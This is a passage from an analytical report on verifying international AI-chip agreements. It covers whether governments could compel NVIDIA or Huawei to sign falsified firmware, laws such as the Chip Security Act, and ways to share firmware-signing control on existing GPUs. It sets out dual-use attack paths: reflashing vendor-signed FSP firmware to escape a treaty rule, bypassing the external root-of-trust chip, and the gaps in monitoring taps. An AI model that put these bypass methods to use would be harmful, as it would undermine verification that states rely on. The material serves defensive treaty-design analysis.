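In a footnote to their reply, prosecutors said they had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key because they thought Apple would like that even less, but they suggested handing them over as an option if Apple wanted to spare its programmers the work. They cited Lavabit, a small email provider that a court had ordered in 2013 to hand over its private encryption key. Lavabit's owner eventually surrendered the key and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalties for his delay without deciding whether the government could lawfully demand the key.

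The Apple case also ended without a decision on the law. On March 21, the day before the hearing, prosecutors said an outside party had shown them another way into the phone. A week later they reported they had the data, and the court canceled its order. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused to use the All Writs Act against Apple in a drug case, although that older phone didn't need new software.

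The US government has asked a vendor to write and sign software for one target, and a judge has agreed. But the request and the order were public, so Apple could rally customers and other technology companies. The request was also part of a criminal investigation, and the government already held the device. The All Writs Act also looks like a poor basis for deceiving a treaty inspector, since a false compute total would not help a court carry out anything.

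### Secret notices and other American powers

A government can make such a demand in secret, as Britain did in 2025. In January the Home Office, the interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to press reports, the notice required Apple to be able to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The law forbids a company to reveal that it has received such a notice, but *The Washington Post* reported this one on February 7.

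Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain and challenged the notice before a special tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the basic facts of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Press reports in October described a new notice limited to British users.

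Britain's demand to Apple concerned backups, not signed firmware, but it is still relevant to a treaty. Britain is not Apple's home government, so a vendor may face orders from any country where it does business. Apple could also withdraw a feature instead of weakening it, which a chip vendor couldn't easily do for GPUs in someone else's data center.

The United States has other powers besides the All Writs Act, though none clearly covers a false compute counter.

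| US law | What the government can require | Use for altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act | Help in carrying out a court's decisions | No higher court has settled whether it covers newly written software |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 702 | Secret help from communications providers in collecting foreign intelligence | Might support spying, but a false total is not surveillance |
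| Defense Production Act | Priority for contracts needed for national defense | Unclear whether it could make a vendor create a deceptive product |
| Export controls | A license before goods, software or technology leave the country | Could hold back an update, but not obviously dictate what it contains |

Of the government's powers, NVIDIA encounters export controls most often. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which formally tells the company that it needs a license to ship to a specific customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). In May 2025 the department used letters to restrict sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction about five weeks later. Restricting GPU firmware the same way could leave Chinese operators without a security fix, which would also hurt a verifier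 that wanted the fix installed.

Governments have also deceived each other through security products without giving the vendor a formal order. *The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to governments around the world, which let the Americans read many of their messages. In 2012 researchers found that Flame, spyware that the *Post* attributed to the United States and Israel, could spread by posing as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft signature.

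The Crypto AG case is better evidence of a government's motive, because the buyers were foreign states and the deception lasted for decades. Flame shows that an intelligence agency may prefer to forge or steal a signature, because an order would reveal the operation to the vendor's staff.

### Chinese law and Huawei

A verifier inspecting Huawei's Ascend chips would have to ask the same questions about the Chinese government. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. Neither law mentions signing altered firmware, but both are broad enough that an official could cite them to demand it.

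Huawei disputes this interpretation. In 2018 it gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the government force equipment makers to install back doors. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he would refuse such a request. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether a company could resist in practice, and he saw no real legal limits on what the government could demand. Apple took its objection to an independent court and published its arguments, but there is no comparable public record of a Chinese company winning such a dispute with the state security agencies.

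Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule also restricts sharing unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organizations. If Huawei found a bug that let a prover forge reports, the Chinese government would learn of it within two days, while a foreign verifier might have to wait for public disclosure. If China were the prover, it could use that time to cheat without ordering any change to the firmware.

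The most relevant allegation that an altered update was actually used comes from Australia. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a Huawei software update installed by an Australian telecom company in 2012 contained malicious code. According to the former officials it interviewed, the code copied communications and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei and the Chinese government denied the allegation, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew of it. If the account is right, an altered update reached one country under the vendor's name, perhaps through infiltrated staff rather than an order to the company.

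British experts had unusual access to Huawei's telecom code through a center that Huawei paid for and the British government oversaw. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious engineering defects and difficulty matching the source code to the software in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That counts somewhat in Huawei's favor, although a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary bug.

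### The Chip Security Act

The American government has so far approached AI chips through proposed laws. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, planned a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing chips from starting if they were not properly licensed. Preventing unlicensed chips from starting would very probably require new firmware, because firmware controls whether a chip starts.

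The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was narrower. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate, and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require chipmakers to include location-verification technology in advanced AI chips before exporting them, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The draft allowed 180 days for this, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study, and barred features that could disable a chip without due process.

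In one method the chip answers a "ping" from a server at a known place. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures the time until the answer arrives. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so after a round trip of $t$ milliseconds the chip can be at most

$d = 100 \times t$ kilometers

away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away.

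According to CSIS, critics worry that smugglers could fool such location checks with proxies or artificial delays. A delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A proxy near the server would work only if it could sign as the chip, so the checks depend on the same protected keys as attestation. CSIS estimates that a firmware update for fast location checks would cost under \$1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million a year, both negligible sums for a vendor with NVIDIA's revenue.

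The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" mechanisms, physical ones, and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have a year to require the first ones. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the law took effect. Exporters would also have to report evidence of tampering.

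In July 2026 lawmakers prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who accused Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4 the defense bill's text was expected within days, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

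If the bill passes in roughly its March form, the Commerce Department will have explicit power to require certain functions in the firmware of exported chips, which would partly settle whether it could legally order a changed update. But the department would have to use that power openly, to find smuggled chips, and consult the public on parts of the rules first. A secret order to undercount computation would need some other legal basis. Rehman also sees a benefit for treaties, because the bill would let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and verifiers could later draw on that record.

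### China's summons over the H20

In July 2025, about two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track their users' location or be disabled remotely. In the statement discussed earlier, NVIDIA denied that its chips have back doors. The regulator did not publish a technical demonstration of a back door.

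The summons is evidence of what other states believe, but it is little evidence of what the US government had done. The regulator based its public case on American claims and proposals about what such chips could do, so it did not need an actual order to argue that Chinese companies should be suspicious.

Beijing had other reasons to complain. The summons came a few weeks after the Trump administration let NVIDIA sell the H20 in China again, at a time when the Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips. CSIS expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking requirements as American overreach. Some of the suspicion may therefore be a bargaining position. But a treaty negotiator would have to deal with it either way, because a government that has publicly accused NVIDIA of hiding back doors can't easily rely on NVIDIA's signature.

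American allies have similar concerns. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry about US control through the jet's software.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA used to say it could not track its products after selling them, according to TechSpot. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that shows customers their GPUs' performance across several data centers. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

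The tool is mostly separate from the signed firmware, a distinction that matters for a treaty. NVIDIA presented it in 2025 as an optional service, with an open-source program that the customer installs on the server. The program reads data from the GPU and sends it to a dashboard, and NVIDIA said the program could not change the GPU's settings. A customer can inspect and remove this program, but can't do either with GSP firmware.

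Signed firmware probably still helps prove a GPU's identity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the location feature would use the GPU's confidential computing functions, along with the time messages took to reach NVIDIA's servers. Those functions depend on the firmware and keys already in the GPU. So NVIDIA could apparently offer the feature without changing its firmware, but anyone relying on the identity check would have to trust that firmware.

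Foster gave a more confident account of NVIDIA's abilities in an interview for an MIT Technology Review article published on November 12, 2026. He said the company's representatives "never put anything in writing" but responded to proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

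Foster's account is secondhand and he favors the bill, but other evidence supports what he says. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also campaigns for the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on the H100. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate and the license to be checked before the GPU could connect. If Congress passed that bill and the check ran in firmware, the home government would be openly ordering a changed update.

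### NVIDIA's decision of November 30

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds rent out AI computing power but are not among the largest cloud providers. NVIDIA described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", and said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is a small part of the world total that Scher and Thiergart estimated.

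A tool that was optional a year earlier is now mandatory for some customers, and its stated purpose includes inspections by the US government. These customers can still see the tool on their servers, but removing it would now break NVIDIA's terms.

The political pressure was intense, with Congress investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted NVIDIA's chips to China. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, gave an 11-hour closed-door interview to two House committees the day after the announcement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China, which he had previously denied. In early October, NVIDIA had answered a question about Fleet Intelligence by calling known diversion insignificant, according to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *NVIDIA*, a report on the Greek site Techblog.

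The same investigation has produced some evidence about how the government deals with NVIDIA. The company says it put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025, although it had received no "is informed" letter about the firm. Gioino notes that Commerce Department investigators had asked for NVIDIA's Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. So NVIDIA apparently acted after an inquiry, without a formal order. Scott has since told the department to preserve its records and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. The list might show how often the government privately directs chip companies, but the letters cover shipments, not firmware.

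The November decision shows that NVIDIA will change what its customers must run when its relations with Washington are at stake. A secret order to sign firmware that gives an inspector false reports would be a much bigger step. By contrast, NVIDIA announced the November policy itself, the policy applies to software that customers can see, and accurate reports serve its purpose. A verifier might welcome the tool as another source of information if the data didn't go only to NVIDIA and the US government.

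### Two readings of the record

An optimistic reading of the evidence is that such an order is unlikely. In the one American case where a court ordered a vendor to write and sign special software, the vendor contested the order and the government withdrew before a ruling. Newspapers reported Britain's secret notice within weeks. The US laws in the table are poorly suited to ordering a vendor to falsify a compute counter, and the proposals for AI chips have been public and mostly about location. A government that signed a treaty presumably wants it to last, and exposure of such an order would damage both the treaty and the country's chip industry.

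On the suspicious view, a home government might order a changed update to gain a secret lead in advanced AI. The US government went to court over one dead man's phone, and it might do much more for such a lead. The Crypto AG case shows that a state will deceive others through security equipment for decades if it can. A government might not need a legal order, because a vendor that depends on export licenses has good reason to agree to an informal request. Chinese officials would need even less formal power, because companies there have less protection against the state.

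The lack of any known order is only weak evidence for the first reading. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a vendor is under a secret order, and that an existing order would have a 30% chance of becoming public within five years. If five years pass without news, the chance falls to

$\dfrac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7\%$.

The 30% is a guess. If leaks are less likely in China, silence about Huawei should reassure a verifier even less.

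Overall, the record makes a demand for altered firmware plausible, especially in a crisis, but doesn't show that either government has made one for AI chips. Several kinds of evidence would strengthen the suspicious reading:

- a higher court upholding an order like the one against Apple
- a law that let officials specify the contents of firmware in secret
- a leaked directive to a chip vendor
- a validly signed image found only on one country's chips

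The last would be the most direct evidence, and a public log would make such an image easier to find. But investigators would still have to work out whether a government, a thief or a dishonest employee was behind it.

The reassuring view would be more plausible if a court ruled that a government can't compel a vendor to sign software, or if a law made it a crime to falsify treaty measurements and protected employees who reported it. A documented case of a vendor refusing a secret order without being punished would also help. For China, the vendor would probably have to be a company that refused the state security agencies and stayed in business.

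Beijing's purchases are a better guide than its statements to whether it really fears back doors in NVIDIA's chips. If it let its military or intelligence agencies rely on new NVIDIA GPUs with current firmware, its complaints about back doors would look more like a bargaining tactic. Its fear would look genuine if it kept those agencies from using NVIDIA's chips even when domestic ones were much slower.

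## Can signing control be moved on chips already built?

If NVIDIA's home government might order a changed update, the verifier will want chips to require more than NVIDIA's signature before they accept firmware. States could require this of future designs, but many of the GPUs they would want to inspect are already in data centers.

On those GPUs, the boot ROM of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) can't be changed, and it starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A hash of the key it trusts is presumably also fixed in fuses at manufacture, so the parties to an agreement couldn't simply replace the key.

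### A last update that demands more signatures

NVIDIA could give up its sole control over GSP firmware signing by releasing one more version of the FSP firmware, called F1 here. F1 would contain the public keys of the treaty's signers and start a GSP image only if the image had NVIDIA's signature and, say, three of five others. The FSP already checks the first-stage GSP image, so F1 would mainly need the extra keys and a loop that counts signatures. The first-stage image would apply the same rule to the main GSP firmware.

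But the rule only works while F1 is running. Suppose NVIDIA later signs an ordinary version, F2, that doesn't have it:

1. The prover's staff write F2 into the board's flash memory, using the update tool or a programmer clipped to the flash chip.
2. They reset the GPU, which stops F1.
3. The boot ROM reads F2, finds a valid NVIDIA signature and starts it.
4. F2 accepts GSP images that only NVIDIA has signed.

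F1 can't prevent this, because it isn't running when the boot ROM checks F2. The same steps would work with any FSP version that NVIDIA signed before F1, unless rollback protection blocks that version.

Rollback protection doesn't help against F2, because NVIDIA chooses F2's security version number. If the counter ends at 32 and F1 burns all 32 fuses to set the highest possible minimum, NVIDIA can still give F2 the number 32. The states would also have used up the counter, so they could not block a flawed version later.

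NVIDIA could rule out F2 by destroying its signing key, but it presumably uses the same key for every other customer's GPUs of that model.

F1 therefore binds NVIDIA only as long as the boot ROM never receives another NVIDIA-signed image. A prover can't produce such an image alone, and NVIDIA can't install one without the data center's help. But they might cooperate, for instance if the United States is the prover and Washington orders it. Inspectors could make this harder by write-protecting and sealing the flash chip, although they would have to break the seal for every FSP repair.

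Tightening a chip's rules through an update has some precedent. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often lets its owner turn off secure boot, and that vendors have tried to remove this option with new firmware. Those attempts had exploitable flaws.

### Fuses that disable or add a key

A more lasting change would alter what the boot ROM accepts. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer approval authority from an untrusted vendor to the verifier by revoking the vendor's key. This would work on a finished GPU only if its designers had included a fuse that makes the ROM ignore NVIDIA's key, empty fuses for the hash of a new one, and ROM code that reads both.

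Without empty fuses, nobody can turn the old hash into a new one, because a fuse only changes from 0 to 1. A 384-bit hash contains about 192 ones. A replacement key would work only if its hash also had a 1 in each of those positions, and the chance of this for a random key is about

$2^{-192} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-58}$.

No search could find such a key. If the chip still allows writing to those fuses, burning just one extra bit would ruin the old hash, but then no known key would match and the GPU could not start any firmware.

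Hopper has fuses that revoke old microcode, but no public account describes a fuse on Hopper or Blackwell that disables NVIDIA's key or stores someone else's. NVIDIA may well have included a backup key in case the first is stolen. The backup would presumably also belong to NVIDIA, so switching to it would not change who controls the firmware.

AMD has published more, but only about its EPYC server CPUs. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, explains that these CPUs leave the factory unlocked. When one first runs in a server with Platform Secure Boot turned on, fuses permanently bind it to the server maker's signing key. A company other than the chip's designer can therefore add its key after manufacture, but this doesn't remove AMD's key. IOActive (2024) found that AMD's security processor checks AMD's root key against a built-in hash before it checks the server maker's key. There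 appears to be no public description of a similar feature on AMD's Instinct accelerators.

Fuses also make mistakes permanent. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* points out that keys burned into fuses lock hardware to one owner, and nobody can reclaim the fuses. If a treaty body lost its key or ceased to exist, GPUs locked to that key could never get new firmware.

Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA propose a reversible alternative in a specification for the Open Compute Project. The owner installs a public key, and the device then requires the owner's signature in addition to any the vendor requires. A second owner key locks the first in place, and the lock persists when the power is off. The owner removes the lock by signing a challenge from the device. Under a treaty, a joint body could hold both keys.

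However, the proposal lets the vendor erase the owner's keys using its own signature, so that it can repair returned devices. Vendors may let owners disable this override, but they don't have to. A change of owner also resets the minimum firmware version to the vendor's baseline, which could let old, flawed versions run again.

The device also accepts the first owner key it receives, so a prover could install its own before the inspectors arrived. The specification recommends including the installed keys in attestation reports, which would let the inspectors detect this. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, but treaty verification would have to account for them because the prover has the hardware. Nothing public shows that NVIDIA has built this scheme into a GPU it sells.

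### The external root of trust as a second gate

On some boards, an external root of trust, Microchip's CEC1736, already checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU's own boot ROM does. If this chip required a treaty body's signature and the boot ROM still required NVIDIA's, new FSP firmware would need both signatures, and the GPU would not have to be changed.

Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024), the data sheet for a standard version of the chip, describes how the controller works. When the power comes on, the controller holds the main processor in reset and cuts it off from the flash memory. The controller's boot ROM checks the controller's firmware, which then checks the images in flash. If the images pass, the controller lets the main processor start. It checks the images again as the processor reads them and can block forbidden reads and writes.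 NVIDIA may have configured its controllers differently.

NVIDIA currently appears to control the chip. It supplies the controller's firmware, and the certificates that identify the controller lead to NVIDIA's root. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support notice about a failed update, names an H100 file containing "cec1736-ecfw", so operators can update the controller in the field after turning off the server's own Secure Boot. No public source states whose key signs that file. NVIDIA's is the most likely, because Microchip says that NVIDIA signs and authenticates the firmware for a different Microchip controller in the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

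Microchip designed the CEC1736 so that its keys could change. The standard version supports 32 keys for the main processor's firmware, and the owner can revoke any of them except the one in use. The original owner can also transfer ownership, either by installing the new owner's details or by authorizing the new owner's public key and letting the new owner complete the transfer. NVIDIA would have to cooperate in both cases, and it would need to have already configured the chips to allow transfers.

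NVIDIA would also have to give up the key that signs the controller's own firmware. If it kept that key, it could release controller firmware that ignored the treaty body, just as it could replace F1 with F2.

The states could instead replace the controller with a new one that contained the treaty body's keys from the start. The controller is a chip 5.5 or 7 millimeters square with 64 or 84 solder contacts underneath, so technicians would have to desolder the old one from each board. If 100,000 GPUs each had one controller and a swap took 30 minutes, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years, which two governments could manage. Without NVIDIA's help, writing firmware that worked with its boards could be harder than swapping the controllers.

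A prover's staff have access to the boards, so they could also get around the controller. They could disconnect it, operate the GPU's reset line themselves, and attach a flash chip containing any FSP image that NVIDIA had signed. The GPU's boot ROM would probably accept that image. The NVIDIA engineer in the SEC2 forum thread wrote that the external chip comes first in the startup chain "if present", which suggests that some GPUs start without one. Microchip's startup flowchart also shows a test-bypass pin that, if enabled, seems to skip the check. The treaty body would want that function permanently disabled and the boards sealed.

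The external chip also checks only what is in flash. The GSP images come with the driver, so NVIDIA could still change them without anyone else's signature, and they are a likely place for a compute counter. F1 could cover this gap:

| Firmware | Could the external chip require treaty signatures? | Could F1 require them? |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Yes | No |
| VBIOS | Yes | Not publicly known |
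| First-stage GSP image | No | Yes |
| Main GSP firmware | No | Yes, through the first-stage image |
| SEC2 firmware | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

With both measures in place, the external chip would block any replacement for F1 that lacked the treaty signatures, and F1 would block any GSP image that lacked them. NVIDIA and the prover could no longer get around the rule with an ordinary update. Someone would have to tamper with each board, and inspectors could look for the damage.

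This combination is the most promising way to share control over existing GPUs, but it needs NVIDIA's help and works only on boards with an external chip. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300, a recent Blackwell system, still list firmware for external roots of trust. NVIDIA says that in the switches for the related GB200 system, some components keep their identity keys in an external root of trust, and others in an internal one or a separate security chip. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to check whether each model has an external chip.

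### When the verifier distrusts the designer

NVIDIA also designed the boot ROM. If the ROM secretly accepted a second key, or skipped the signature check after a particular command, it wouldn't matter who held the official signing key. Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security research often treats the factory as untrusted. Guarding against an untrusted designer is harder, because a chip that matches its design could still contain a back door.

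Inspectors can't settle this from the GPU's own reports, because the GPU's firmware helps produce them. Baker and colleagues expect attestation to catch at least the less sophisticated cases, but inspectors would have to examine the silicon to catch the rest.

Inspectors would take a random sample of GPUs and remove each chip's layers one by one, scanning every layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometers. To save time, they could use a separate chip for each layer and scan them all at once. A hundred H100s at \$30,000 each would cost \$3 million, and each layer would need several scans to remove noise. Inspectors could reduce the work by scanning only the security processor and the memory that holds its startup code.

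The inspectors would then compare the scans with the design in two steps:

1. They check that the chip's physical layout matches the layout the vendor disclosed.
2. They check that this layout produces the circuit the vendor described, with nothing added.

For the second step, the inspectors could reconstruct the circuit from the layout, which chip companies already do in patent disputes and when investigating failures. They could also rerun the software that generated the layout, but it may give a different result each time, and designing a single modern chip can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. After that, someone still has to search the circuit for a back door. Baker and colleagues add that even an open-source root of trust could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip, so the inspectors would have to trace its connections too.

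Sampling works well for finding a back door in the design, because every chip of that model would contain it. It is much less likely to catch a few altered chips. If 10 GPUs out of 100,000 were different, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of including one. The factory sets fuses separately on each chip, so the fuses in a dismantled GPU don't prove how the fuses are set in the GPUs still running.

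Baker and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA might lose less than it seems by disclosing its designs, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips, but this argument may not persuade NVIDIA.

### Replacing the chips

If inspection found a flaw in the boot ROM, no update could repair it. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement with 4 million H100s at \$30,000 each:

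$4{,}000{,}000 \times 30{,}000 = 120 \text{ billion dollars}$.

They chose 4 million because one study estimated that NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023, and sales have grown a lot since. The total covers only the GPUs, not labor or lost computing time. But a treaty might apply to far fewer chips. Replacing 100,000 at the same price would cost \$3 billion.

Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones is cheaper, but it could take most of a decade. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the older chips would stop mattering for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work, or longer if growth in computing power slows. The replacements would help only if the verifier trusted their design more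 than the old one.

### Trusted devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that relies much less on the GPU's firmware. The states would attach separate devices to the data center's equipment and check whether the devices' readings fit what the prover says it is running. Network taps would record a random sample of the data moving between machines, and other sensors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier could also rerun random segments of a declared training run on computers that both states had helped to secure.

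Both sides would have to trust these devices. The prover would worry about spying and sabotage, and the verifier about tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that the states develop together, with teardowns of a random sample and physical limits on what the devices can transmit. The devices should be easier to secure than a GPU because they don't need to be fast and the states can choose who makes them. Success still isn't guaranteed, since even a certified Intel security module was broken in 2020 by a graduate student with a laptop.

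The devices would also capture less information than firmware inside the GPU could. A tap between individual GPUs would have to handle terabytes per second on NVIDIA's proprietary links. Taps between servers are more practical, at around 100 gigabytes per second, but they miss traffic that stays inside a server. Even at that rate, the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only samples. Encrypted traffic would be useless unless the prover shared the keys. A small violation could also fall within the margin of error of the power readings and go undetected.

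Rerunning a workload can also make the verifier depend on the vendor again, because the simplest way to reproduce results from an NVIDIA GPU is to use another one. The prover could avoid this by converting its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. Emulating the GPU in software would also remove the dependence, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation.

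Installation could mean adding millions of devices, because high accuracy might require one for every GPU. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing each server's network card or management controller with a version that has the monitoring built in. They warn that an attacker could disconnect such an add-on more easily than hardware inside the GPU, so it might need a secure enclosure.

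These devices also run firmware that someone has to sign. The states could sign it jointly, as in FlexHEG. They would still have to agree on who the signers are and how many must sign, but they could build those rules into the boot ROM before making the first device.
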